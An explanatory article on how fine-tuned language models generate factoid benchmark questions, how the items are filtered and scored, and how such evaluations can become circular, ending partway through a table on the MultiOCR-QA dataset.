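# Benchmark questions written by fine-tuned language models: how they are made, how they are checked, and when the evaluation becomes circular

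## What a generated benchmark item is, and why models are asked to write them

A benchmark for language models is a collection of questions with recorded answers. Researchers score a model by the share of questions it answers correctly, judged against those recorded answers. People used to write nearly all such questions, but now a language model often writes them from a source text, and researchers use them to test other models. Some developers prompt an existing model to write the questions. Others first fine-tune one, which means training it further on examples of the task, in this case passages paired with good questions. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, chose fine-tuning because an off-the-shelf model also produces open-ended questions, and they wanted only short factual ones.

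The following passage is invented. Neither the lighthouse nor its keeper exists.

> The Harrow Point lighthouse was finished in 1887. Its first keeper, Ada Lunn, lit it on 3 March 1888 and served for 31 years.

A model might turn this into the question "How long did Ada Lunn serve as keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse?" with the answer "31 years". The question and its recorded answer make one *item*. The source text is the item's *passage*, and the recorded answer is its *answer key*, whether or not it is correct. If the model writes "When did the Harrow Point lighthouse first shine?" and records "1887", then 1887 is the key, even though the passage gives 3 March 1888. Both are *factoid questions*, which have a short, checkable answer such as a name, date, place or number, unlike "Why did Lunn stay so long?"

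### Who does what

The *generator* writes the items. A *filter model* selects which items to keep, for instance by answering each question from the passage and discarding those where the model's answer differs from the key. The *tested model* is the model whose ability researchers want to measure. The *grader*, which can be a string-matching rule or another language model, checks whether the tested model's response matches the key.

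One model often does several of these jobs. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and at least five of them were also on the panel of ten that answered the tests. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) used Llama 4 Maverick to write questions, to reword the human-written questions used for comparison, and to score the quality of the generated ones. The generators in both papers were prompted, but a fine-tuned generator can also be related to the models being tested. Piryani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to write questions, and two of the six models they tested were also Llamas. Such overlap can make an evaluation circular, meaning that the test depends on the models it is used to evaluate.

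### The dataset most generators learn from

Generators usually learn from examples in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented in *SQuAD* (2016). They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia, split them into paragraphs, and paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph in about four minutes. The worker typed a question and then highlighted the smallest stretch of the paragraph that answered it, so every answer is a *span*, a run of words copied from the passage. The researchers asked workers to write questions in their own words and disabled copy and paste to encourage this. The process produced 107,785 items. Fine-tuned generators often pick an answer from the passage first and then write a question for it, the reverse of the workers' order.

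SQuAD includes more than factoid questions. In the part that Rajpurkar and colleagues analysed, dates and other numbers made up 19.8% of the answers and proper names 32.6%. Most of the rest were common noun phrases such as "property damage". A generator trained on SQuAD also learns from some items with questionable answer keys. When the researchers checked 192 items by hand, they disagreed with the key, or saw more than one right answer, in 6.1% of them.

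### With the passage and without it

What the lighthouse item measures depends on whether the tested model receives the passage. If it does, a right answer suggests that it can find a fact in a text. If it receives only the question, it must have stored the fact during training. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) likens the two settings to open-book and closed-book exams. In that paper the open book is a whole corpus to search, whereas a test built from passages normally supplies the one passage that holds the answer. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) specifies that a model in the closed-book setting gets no external knowledge. Because Harrow Point does not exist, every model's closed-book score should be zero apart from lucky guesses.

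In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested small open models on the same SQuAD questions without the original paragraph (closed-book) and with it, using only questions whose answers they had found in the models' training data. The best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, got 16.7% right closed-book and 72.1% with the paragraph. The larger models were more than twice as accurate closed-book on facts that were common in the training data as on facts that were rare there, so a closed-book test partly measures how often a fact appears on the web.

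Part of the gap between 16.7% and 72.1% probably has nothing to do with memory. SQuAD's writers had the paragraph in front of them, and some of their questions, such as "What day was the game played on?", make no sense without it. Closed-book testing needs *standalone questions*, which a reader can understand without seeing the passage. Majurski and Matuszek therefore had a model reword the question about the game to ask for the date on which Super Bowl 50 took place at Levi's Stadium.

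Open-book testing has a different weakness, since a model that has memorised the fact can answer without reading the document. *YourBench* (2025), a framework that generates tests from documents a user supplies, includes 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, so that models available at the time would have to rely on the text. This protection weakens as developers train newer models on later data.

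### Marking one response

If the answer key is "31 years" and the tested model responds "She served for 31 years", a human marker would accept the response, but the common scoring rules would give it different scores.

*Exact match* requires the response and the key to be the same string. The SQuAD version ignores punctuation and articles and accepts any of several human answers, but this response still scores 0 because it contains extra words.

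*Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the response's five words are in the key, so precision is 2/5. Both of the key's words are in the response, so recall is 2/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 0.4 × 1) / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57

A *"contains"* score requires only that the key appear somewhere in the response, which it does, so the score is 1.

Each rule has its own way of going wrong:

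| Key | Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 years | She served for 31 years | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 31 years | 30 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 31 years | 131 years | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 March 1888 | March 3, 1888 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The wrong answer "30 years" gets almost as high an F1 score as the right answer written as a full sentence. "131 years" passes the contains test because it includes the characters "31 years". Matching whole words would prevent this. F1 ignores word order, so a date that fails the other two tests gets full marks.

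The choice of scoring rule can affect a result more than anything else. On English questions with clean text, Piryani and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.3% by contains, which counts a response as right if a correct answer appears anywhere in it, and 0.3% by exact match, mostly because the model answers in sentences. People lose marks under exact match too. On SQuAD's test set, one person's answers matched the others' exactly only 77.0% of the time, and the mismatches were usually because someone had highlighted an extra word or two. The names of the rules are not reliable either. Gu and colleagues report scores of 16.7% and 72.1% as exact match, but they used the contains rule. When they used a language model as the grader instead, the scores rose to 22.8% and 77.9%.

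### Why not just pay people?

Saving money and time is a strong reason to automate question writing, especially for expert questions. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test on understanding AI research papers, paid its question writers a base rate of 30 yuan per question and cost about 50,000 yuan in all. Annotators for *RPC-Bench* (2026), also on research papers, needed five to six minutes per question. By contrast, *YourBench* produced new versions of seven subject tests from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, for under $15. *MMBench-Live* (2026) estimates that building a set of 6,000 image questions by hand costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and takes one to two months, while its own automated update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours.

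Plain factoid questions were never that expensive for people to write, though. SQuAD's rates paid 60 cents for four minutes of work, which produced up to five questions, so each cost as little as 12 cents before fees and second opinions. *FinInteract* (2026), which generates deliberately ambiguous questions about financial filings, spent 31 cents in model fees per accepted item, because only about one candidate passage in nine yielded a usable item. That figure excludes the cost of human spot checks. For items like the lighthouse one, speed is a better reason to use a model than cost. All these figures for automated generation come from prompted models, and a fine-tuned generator adds the cost of its training.

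Old tests also stop being useful. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher on this index. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, which favours generation because extra items take little effort to produce. However, the index partly builds in this result, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Fully synthetic benchmarks did not appear saturated, but they were too new for the team to draw a conclusion.

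Another problem is leakage, where test questions end up in training data. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, consider this nearly inevitable for public questions, given how much text developers now collect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers direct evidence from an experiment that gave four base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, including the answers. When leaked items earned no credit, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

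The same experiment found much less leakage in the tests that most resemble factoid items. None of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, or more than 3.3% of DROP, which asks questions about passages. An item counted only if a model reproduced all of it word for word, so the low figures do not prove that the models never saw these tests. But the best-documented leaks are in other kinds of benchmark. A newly generated set starts out clean, but it can leak once somebody publishes it.

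The case I find hardest to answer with more crowdworkers is the language or subject that has no test at all.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks. The ten best-resourced languages had tests in a median of 14 task categories, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests in one to three. Translation from English accounted for 56% of the cases in which a dataset covered a language. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that scores on translated tests agreed less well with local people's judgements (0.47) than scores on locally made tests did (0.68). Specialist fields have the same gap in language coverage. Of the 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), 45 include English, while Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese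 and Russian each appear in about two to six. Majurski and Matuszek consider it impractical for people to build a test for every domain.

A model can write questions directly from text in the target language. For *MultiWikiQA*, Smart (2025) prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with Wikipedia articles in 306 languages and got 1.2 million reading items. Belebele, the broadest earlier set that Smart cites, has 900 multiple-choice questions in each of 122 languages.

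### Training items and test items

Developers used generated questions for training long before they used them for testing. By 2016, programs had made more than a million training questions by blanking out names in news summaries. Some developers still use generated questions only for training. *RPC-Bench* kept model-written items in its training set but paid people to annotate the validation and test sets, while Smart used generated items for both training and testing.

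The difference matters because an error affects training and testing differently. For example, the item that asks when the lighthouse first shone gives 1887, the year it was finished, as the answer. Among thousands of training items, one wrong answer usually has little effect unless the generator keeps making the same mistake. In a test, every model that reads the passage correctly loses credit on that item, and any model that confuses finishing the lighthouse with lighting it gains credit.

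Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the rate at which it reproduces the wrong keys. Its measured score is then

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *m*·*e*

If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that gets 95% of the sound items right and never reproduces a wrong key scores 81%. A weaker model that gets 90% of the sound items right, but makes the generator's mistake on half of the badly keyed ones, scores higher, at 84%. These numbers are hypothetical, but 15% is plausible. Annotators judged about 85% of the questions in *YourBench* valid, although they rejected some for being unclear rather than for having bad answers.

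The Icelandic part of MultiWikiQA shows how flawed an unchecked test can be. Volunteers rated its questions as better than "mostly natural", but the survey told them to ignore whether a question had an answer. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, then examined 250 of the items and found flaws in more than half, counting errors of language as well as fact. One question, written from an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, is about the parents of a Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions, and the answer key gives Salvör's parents. Another Icelandic set, in which people checked and corrected items written by GPT-4o, was much better, though it still contained some errors.

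## Training a model to pick answers and then write questions

A generator has to produce two things from each passage: a question and its answer key. Most fine-tuned generators produce the key first. Their developers want a model of p(question, answer | passage), the probability of each possible item given the passage, and they split it into two factors that are easier to learn:

p(question, answer | passage) = p(answer | passage) × p(question | answer, passage)

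The factor p(answer | passage) covers *answer extraction*, picking out pieces of the passage that could serve as answers. For the lighthouse passage, it should give "31 years" a high probability and "it on" almost none. The factor p(question | answer, passage) covers *question generation*, writing a question whose answer is a given piece of the passage. Given "31 years", it should give a high probability to questions about how long Ada Lunn served.

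The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact whether the answer or the question comes first. The order matters in practice because each factor is a trained model that makes mistakes, and a bad choice in the first step leads to a bad result in the second.

Most experiments on these generators date from 2020 to 2023, when developers mainly wanted training data. They judged a generator by training a separate answering model on the generated items and testing it on questions that people had written. A high score shows that the answering model learned a lot from the items, but not what share of the answer keys are right, which matters more in a benchmark.

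### Turning a question-answering dataset round

Nobody has to write new training data for the two steps. A record in SQuAD contains a passage, a question and an answer. An answering model takes the passage and question as input and learns to produce the answer. Developers rearrange the same three parts to train a generator. If the lighthouse item were a SQuAD record, it would give these training pairs:

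| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Passage, and "How long did Ada Lunn serve as keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse?" | 31 years |
| Answer extraction | Passage | 31 years |
| Question generation | Passage, and "31 years" | How long did Ada Lunn serve as keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse? |

In a longer passage, "1888" might occur several times, so the input should show which occurrence the question is about. Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, put a marker on each side of the answer. To extract answers, they instead put the markers around a whole sentence, and the model picks an answer from that sentence.

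The rearranged records are less reliable training data for answer extraction than for question generation. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote at most five questions per paragraph and wrote no question for many usable answers. If none of them had written a question whose answer was 1887, training would lower the probability of extracting 1887, even though it is a good answer.

Even so, learning from the records can work much better than a simple rule. Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, compared several answer extractors while keeping the question generator the same. When the extractor just tagged named entities, the resulting answering model reached 59.3% exact match on SQuAD. With a fine-tuned extractor it reached 79.1%, and with answers that people had chosen, 83.7%. The fine-tuned extractor gives every candidate span *a* a score *f*(*a*),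 which it computes from the span's first and last tokens together (a token is a word or piece of a word). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(*a* | passage) = exp *f*(*a*) / Σ exp *f*(*a*′)

The sum runs over all candidate spans. A version that chose the start and end of the span separately tended to pick the same answers repeatedly, and scored 77.2%.

The gap of nearly 20 points between the tagger and the fine-tuned extractor probably overstates what a benchmark developer would gain from fine-tuning. Only about half of SQuAD's answers are named entities, so the tagger couldn't supply the common noun phrases that make up much of the rest. A developer who wants only names, dates, places and numbers doesn't need those phrases.

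For question generation, the model learns to predict the human-written question one token at a time. Training lowers this loss:

L = −Σ log p(q_t | q_1 … q_(t−1), answer, passage)

Here q_t is the question's t-th token, and the sum runs over the question's tokens only. Suppose the human question is "How long did Lunn serve?" and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 for "How", 0.9 for "long", 0.95 for "did", 0.5 for "Lunn", 0.6 for "serve" and 0.95 for the question mark. These invented numbers multiply to about 0.097, so the loss is −ln 0.097 ≈ 2.33. A large part of it comes from "How". The model may have put much of its probability on "For", as in "For how many years did Lunn serve?", an equally good question. That doesn't lower the loss, which depends only on the probability of the wording in the dataset, so the generator learns the style of the people who wrote its training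 questions.

Leaving the passage out of the training loss focuses training on writing the question, since the passage is usually many times longer. Models with a separate encoder for the input, such as Google's T5 and Facebook's BART, leave it out automatically. If a model processes the input and output as a single sequence, the developer has to exclude the passage deliberately. Puri and colleagues instead trained one such model, OpenAI's GPT-2, to predict every token of the passage, answer and question in turn. They still got useful questions, so excluding the passage is sensible but not essential.

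The generator's pretraining matters more. Puri and colleagues' answering model scored 80.7% with human-chosen answers and questions from a pretrained GPT-2 generator of 345 million parameters. When they trained the same generator from scratch on SQuAD alone, the score fell to 42.7%. With a generator of 8.3 billion parameters, the score was 84.9%, close to the 86.3% achieved with human questions.

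### The lighthouse passage, step by step

From the lighthouse passage, an answer extractor might propose these candidates:

> Harrow Point; 1887; Ada Lunn; Lunn; 3 March 1888; March 1888; 31 years

Two pairs overlap. "Lunn" and "Ada Lunn" name the same person, and "March 1888" is part of "3 March 1888". A simple rule is to keep the longer span when one contains the other, which leaves five answers. The generator then writes one question for each:

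| Answer key | Question |
|---|---|
| Harrow Point | Which lighthouse was finished in 1887? |
| 1887 | When was the Harrow Point lighthouse finished? |
| Ada Lunn | Who was the first keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse? |
| 3 March 1888 | On what date did Ada Lunn light the Harrow Point lighthouse? |
| 31 years | How long did Ada Lunn serve as keeper of the Harrow Point lighthouse? |

Four of these questions would be acceptable. The one about Harrow Point works only if the passage is supplied, because other lighthouses may well have been finished in 1887.

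The number of items depends on how many answers the extractor may take. Ushio and colleagues' extractor takes one answer per sentence, so this two-sentence passage would give at most two items. Puri and colleagues took up to five per sentence, the number that worked best in their tests. They also found that extracting from one sentence at a time worked better than extracting from the whole paragraph.

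### Variety against error

A trained generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer must choose a rule for turning those probabilities into text. Suppose the key is "31 years" and the generator has written "How long did Ada Lunn". It gives "serve" a probability of 0.70, "work" 0.15, "stay" 0.08, "live" 0.04 and all other tokens together 0.03.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, here "serve". *Beam search* extends several of the most likely partial questions at once, and often produces near-copies of one question. *Nucleus sampling* draws at random from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*. With *p* = 0.9 the group is "serve", "work" and "stay", and with *p* = 0.95 it also includes "live". The generator would then write "How long did Ada Lunn live?" about 4% of the time, and "31 years"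 would be the wrong key for that question.

Measurements show the same trade-off, though they measure error only roughly. *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (2022) scored generated questions with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. It compared several questions written for the same answer with one another, so a lower score meant more variety. Questions from a variant of beam search that encourages differences scored 74.8, and the most varied nucleus samples scored 25.5. But the top question from nucleus sampling matched the human question less well, at 10.6 against 13.4. *Diversify Question Generation with Retrieval-Augmented Style Transfer* (2023) also found that nucleus sampling on SQuAD gave more variety but a weaker match with the human questions. A weaker match isn't always an error, since "For how many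 years" is as good as "How long".

In both papers, though, the best of several nucleus samples came closer to the human question than the best from most other methods. Sampling widely can therefore help if the developer can reliably choose the best result.

More varied questions have seemed to make better training data, even if some contain errors. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, found that beam search produced fewer distinct answers than sampling and often repeated the same question with slight changes. With five items per passage, a model trained on beam-search items scored 49.7% exact match on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, while one trained on sampled items scored 52.2%. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021)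 reports hardly any difference between decoding methods. Nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.75 did slightly better, but the researchers chose beam search because it was about twice as efficient.

A wrong answer key does more harm in a benchmark than in training data, so correctness matters more relative to variety. The five lighthouse questions already differ because they have different answers, so a developer can vary the answers and keep each question close to the generator's safest wording. Some bad output is easy to catch. Puri and colleagues trained their generator to begin and end each question with a fixed word, and discarded any output missing either one. This removed text that rambled or broke off, and raised their answering model's score from 75.5% to 80.7%.

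### One model or two

The two steps don't need two models. Ushio and colleagues compared three designs, all of which they trained on SQuAD:

- a *pipeline*, with one model for answer extraction and another for question generation;
- a *multitask* model, which learns both tasks, with a short instruction at the start of the input to say which one to do;
- an *end-to-end* model, which reads a paragraph and writes out a whole list of questions and answers in one go.

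They ran each generator on Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, New York Times articles and Reddit posts. They then trained a small answering model on the resulting items and tested it on human-written questions about the same kinds of text. The table gives the answering model's average F1 and exact match when the generators were the large versions of T5 and BART.

| Design | T5-large: F1 / exact match | BART-large: F1 / exact match |
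|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 52.0 / 33.9 | 51.7 / 34.0 |
| Multitask | 49.5 / 30.9 | 54.3 / 36.7 |
| End-to-end | 53.7 / 37.3 | 17.5 / 10.2 |

Training on human-written items gave 53.3 / 37.3, so the best generators did about as well as people. But the T5 pipeline produced about 12,200 training items per kind of text and the end-to-end T5 about 6,600, while people had written only about 3,100. When Ushio and colleagues cut the generated sets to the size of the human ones, none beat the human-written items.

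That equal-sized comparison is more useful for benchmarks, where a developer cares more about the quality of each item than the number of items. The end-to-end T5 did better than the multitask BART in this comparison, although the two had been about level before. The pipeline and multitask designs process every sentence separately, which the researchers estimate takes 9.2 times as much computation as the end-to-end design, and the pipeline also needs twice the memory.

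The collapse of the end-to-end BART model is harder to generalize from. Ushio and colleagues suggest that T5 had been pretrained on structured text and BART had not. If so, the failure should matter less with today's models, which routinely write lists in a fixed format. The best design also depended on the base model (end-to-end for T5, multitask for BART), and both are now several generations old.

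### Question first or answer first

Picking the answer first guarantees that the answer is in the passage only when the extractor selects a span of the text. A model that generates the answer token by token, as in all of Ushio and colleagues' designs, can write something that the passage doesn't contain, so the developer has to check with a simple text search.

The guarantee does not cover whether the question fits the answer. In the first section's item asking when the lighthouse first shone, the key, 1887, is in the passage but answers a different question. Puri and colleagues print a real example, a passage about Einstein with several questions written for the same answer. The human-written question asks which theory Einstein had reservations about, which according to the passage is quantum mechanics. The question from the 8.3-billion-parameter generator asks which theory he contributed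 to indirectly, which is quantum field theory, so at most one of these two questions can fit the answer.

Shakeri and colleagues tried to reduce such mismatches by changing the order in which the question and answer are generated. They fine-tuned BART as a *joint generator*, a model that writes both the question and its answer. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the whole item, −log p(answer, question | passage), so it includes the answer's tokens as well as the question's. They tested three versions. The first writes the answer and then the question, and the second writes the question and then the answer. The third also writes the question first, but then feeds it back in with the passage for a second pass, so that the model can process the full question and passage together before answering.

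They compared these with their own pipeline, in which one model picked answer spans and another wrote the questions. The table shows the exact-match scores of question-answering models trained only on the generated items. NewsQA contains questions about CNN articles, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Generator | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, answer first | 48.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
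| Joint, answer first | 47.8 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Joint, question first | 49.8 | 43.1 | 42.5 |
| Question first, answer in a second pass | 52.6 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

Question-first generation did best on all three. The difference in filters doesn't explain the result. The pipeline's items went through a round-trip filter, which keeps an item only if a model answers the question with the recorded key, while the other generators' items were filtered by the generator's own probabilities. But the two-pass generator still led clearly when its items also went through a round-trip filter (53.1, 45.0 and 45.0). Shakeri and colleagues think an answer chosen before its question is more likely to include stray words or break off too soon.

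This method does not guarantee that the answer occurs in the passage. In 10% to 15% of the samples it did not, and the researchers discarded those items. This is a small loss when the generator can write more.

Writing the answer last doesn't ensure a match either. One of the two-pass generator's sample items asks for the 95% confidence range of "the mutation analysis". The answer key, 87.1–99.9%, is in the passage, but it is the range for a test of how specifically a gene marks cancer in lymph nodes. Another item asks how old a group of schoolchildren were and gives "five" as the answer, but the article says only that some were as young as five. Writing the question first seems to give a benchmark fewer bad items to start with, but the items still need to be checked.

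### The habits a generator inherits

Fine-tuning lets a developer specify the questions and answers they want through examples instead of a description. Someone who wants factoid questions can keep only the SQuAD records whose answers are names, dates, places or numbers, drop those with answers longer than five words, and train on the rest. The generator learns the question type, answer length and style together from these records. Piryani and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to get this kind of control.

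The generator also learns whatever else the examples have in common. Shakeri and colleagues note that their generators wrote the same types of question as SQuAD even when given movie plots and medical abstracts. SQuAD questions also tend to mention "the game" without naming it, and a generator presumably learns this just as easily.

The best-measured habit of question generators is copying words from the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, define the overlap between a question and its passage as the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. For a passage about iPods in business, a crowdworker asked, "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" Only 4 of its 14 words and punctuation marks are in the passage, an overlap of 0.29. Given the same passage and answer, a generator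 wrote, "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", with an overlap of 0.64. All four SQuAD-trained generators that Shinoda and colleagues examined copied more than SQuAD's own writers did.

Copying matters most in an open-book test, because a tested model can find the answer by looking for the sentence with the same words. An answering model wrongly answered "entertainment" to the crowdworker's iPod question. It is less clear how much easier copying makes a whole test. On one part of SQuAD, a large BERT model (an answering model from 2018) scored 87.1% on questions with an overlap above 0.3 and 78.7% on the rest. On another part, the gap was only 1.4 points. All four generators were recurrent networks, which developers no longer use for this task, so we can't infer from the study how much a current generator copies.

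Newer models can still learn to copy if the training rewards it. In *InPars+*, Krastev, Hamar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write search queries for documents. For each document they took three queries, one from the dataset, one from the 8B model and one from a 70B model. They scored each query by how closely it resembled the document, then trained the 8B model to prefer the highest-scoring query to the lowest. The tuned model's queries scored higher, but sometimes because they repeated the document. In one example from the paper, the reference text scored 36.1 and the tuned model's copy scored 99.6. The researchers had to set an upper limit on the score to keep such copies out of the training data.

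Prompted models have habits as well. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) compared questions that five models wrote for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject's concepts and how they relate. Gemini tended to write short, direct questions, while Kimi K2 and Llama 3.2 3B consistently wrote longer and more complicated ones. A developer who prompts a model gets its habits but can ask for different ones, whereas a developer who fine-tunes chooses the training examples and has to check them for unwanted habits.

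### Does fine-tuning still pay?

When Puri and Shakeri's teams did their work, a general model could not write usable questions from an instruction alone, but GPT-4 later could. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) added generated items to small training sets. They compared items from GPT-4, given one or two examples in its prompt, with items from a T5 generator fine-tuned on SQuAD. On questions about COVID-19, an answering model scored 25.8% exact match with no added items, 19.7% with items from T5, and 30.8% with items from GPT-4 given one example. On questions about policies, the corresponding scores were 30.6%, 30.1% and 32.2%. T5's items led to a better score on technical support questions, but that test had only nine examples, and the difference was two answers.

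GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison because it was given examples from the target dataset and also wrote new passages in the same style, whereas T5 was fine-tuned only on SQuAD. Still, the result shows that a generator fine-tuned on the wrong kind of question can do harm, since the COVID-19 model performed worse with T5's items than with none.

Krastev and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running the same Llama model with and without tuning. They used its queries to train a model that ranks search results, then tested the ranking model on four collections. With the original prompts, tuning made the results worse on three of the four. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, tuning helped on two and hurt on two. Changing the prompt helped more than tuning did. Asking the untuned model to reason step by step improved the results on all four collections.

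Two studies from the second half of 2026 support fine-tuning much more clearly. In August, Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, trained small models to write questions that help another model extract facts from medical texts. In one example, a patient who starts taking paroxetine develops four side effects. The second model extracted two of them when asked the general question "What adverse drug reaction occurred?" and all four when asked a set of more specific questions.

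The researchers built the training data with a feedback loop. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a document and the facts to be found in it, and had it write questions about those facts. The model rewrote any question that gave a fact away, then used the questions to extract facts from the document. It compared the results with the correct facts and revised the questions to catch what it had missed. The best set of questions from each loop became one of 12,820 training examples. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write such questions when given only the document.

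Questions from both sizes of the fine-tuned Qwen3 model led to a mean F1 of 62.7 across four datasets and five extraction models. F1 here compares whole facts rather than single words. Without fine-tuning, questions from the same two models led to scores of 53.1 and 52.6. Questions from three larger prompted models also led to lower scores, with 45.7 for GPT-OSS-120B, 54.9 for GPT-5.2 and 60.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score for questions based on experts' guidelines was also lower, at 61.3.

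The margin over the strongest alternatives is small. The score of 62.7 comes from the best of three mixtures of training data for each model. With a single mixture, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 and the 8-billion-parameter model 61.3. Both still beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the larger model only tied with the experts' questions. The experts' questions were still better on the two of the four datasets with the least training data. On three further datasets from outside medicine, fine-tuning clearly helped on one, hurt on another and made little difference on the third.

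Some of the gain seems to come from asking fewer unnecessary questions. In an earlier test, prompted GPT-OSS-120B wrote more than five questions for each kind of fact, which led the extraction models to produce so many false facts that they did better with no questions at all. Fine-tuning taught the small models to ask only about the facts that were wanted. A benchmark generator would benefit from the same skill, but it would need a different training goal. Sharif and colleagues rewarded questions that GPT-OSS-120B could answer well, whereas a benchmark also needs questions that some models get wrong. A generator trained this way would favour questions that suit one particular model, which could make the evaluation circular.

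*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, October 2026) reported a similar result for clarifying questions. If a chatbot has just described two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card", the chatbot should ask which one. The researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite models, with about 3 billion parameters, on 3,509 conversations. In 96.6% of cases, the best of them correctly judged whether a clarifying question was needed. With a prompt alone, the same model scored 64.8% and the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1%. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were unnecessary requests for clarification.

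The fine-tuned models also wrote better questions. He and colleagues checked whether each question offered the user the right options, and the two fine-tuned Granite models scored about 89 F1, against 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores cover only the cases in which a model asked a question when one was needed, so each model was scored on a slightly different set. The options GPT-5.6 Sol listed were right as often as the small models' options, but it left out more of the right ones. Fine-tuning a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the same conversations gave worse results than fine-tuning the small ones, so the training examples mattered more than model size.

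The training conversations included hard negatives, which are queries that look ambiguous but aren't, such as one that refers to "this division" after the user has named a division. Removing the hard negatives sharply reduced accuracy on borderline cases. A benchmark developer could similarly show the generator answers that look suitable but aren't, and train it not to pick them.

The two 2026 studies show that a few thousand well-chosen examples can make a small open model perform as well as much larger prompted ones on a narrow kind of question. However, neither study had its models write factoid items for a benchmark, and the models that the fine-tuned ones beat are no longer the strongest available. Fine-tuning is useful when a developer needs many items in one fixed style, or has documents that must not leave the organisation's own computers. The case for it is weaker when the developer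 can send passages to a current frontier model with clear instructions and a few good items to imitate. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, the traditional recipe, has the least support, since it teaches a modern model to imitate questions that crowdworkers wrote in under a minute each.

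## A dataset built this way, from source text to scores

Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data*, used the traditional method to build MultiOCR-QA, a benchmark of short factual questions about historical documents. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page into text, but it makes many mistakes on old print. The researchers wanted to know how badly those mistakes affect a model that answers questions from the text.

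Each passage comes in two versions, the raw OCR output and a corrected text. A model answers each question twice, once from each version, and the difference between its two scores shows how much the OCR errors reduce its performance. The researchers described the dataset in February 2025 and published a revised account in November, with different figures for English.

### From corrected text to items

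Piryani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B Instruct separately for each language, on 24,464 questions from SQuAD, 23,919 from a French counterpart called FQuAD and 13,722 from GermanQuAD. They then prompted each version first to pick answers from a corrected passage and then to write a question for each answer. This produced 941 English, 10,522 French and 44,607 German items.

Three filters then removed questions that didn't end in a question mark, duplicates, and items with very long answers, which the researchers thought were probably made up. According to the paper, the remaining items were factually accurate, but none of the filters tests accuracy. The faulty lighthouse item, which asks when the light first shone and gives 1887 as the answer, would pass all three.

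The reported numbers don't quite add up either:

| | Generated | Reported removed | Difference | Reported final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 941 | 66 | 875 | 875 |
| French | 10,522 | 530 | 9,992 | 10,004 |
| German | 44,607 | 7,210 | 37,397 | 39,200 |

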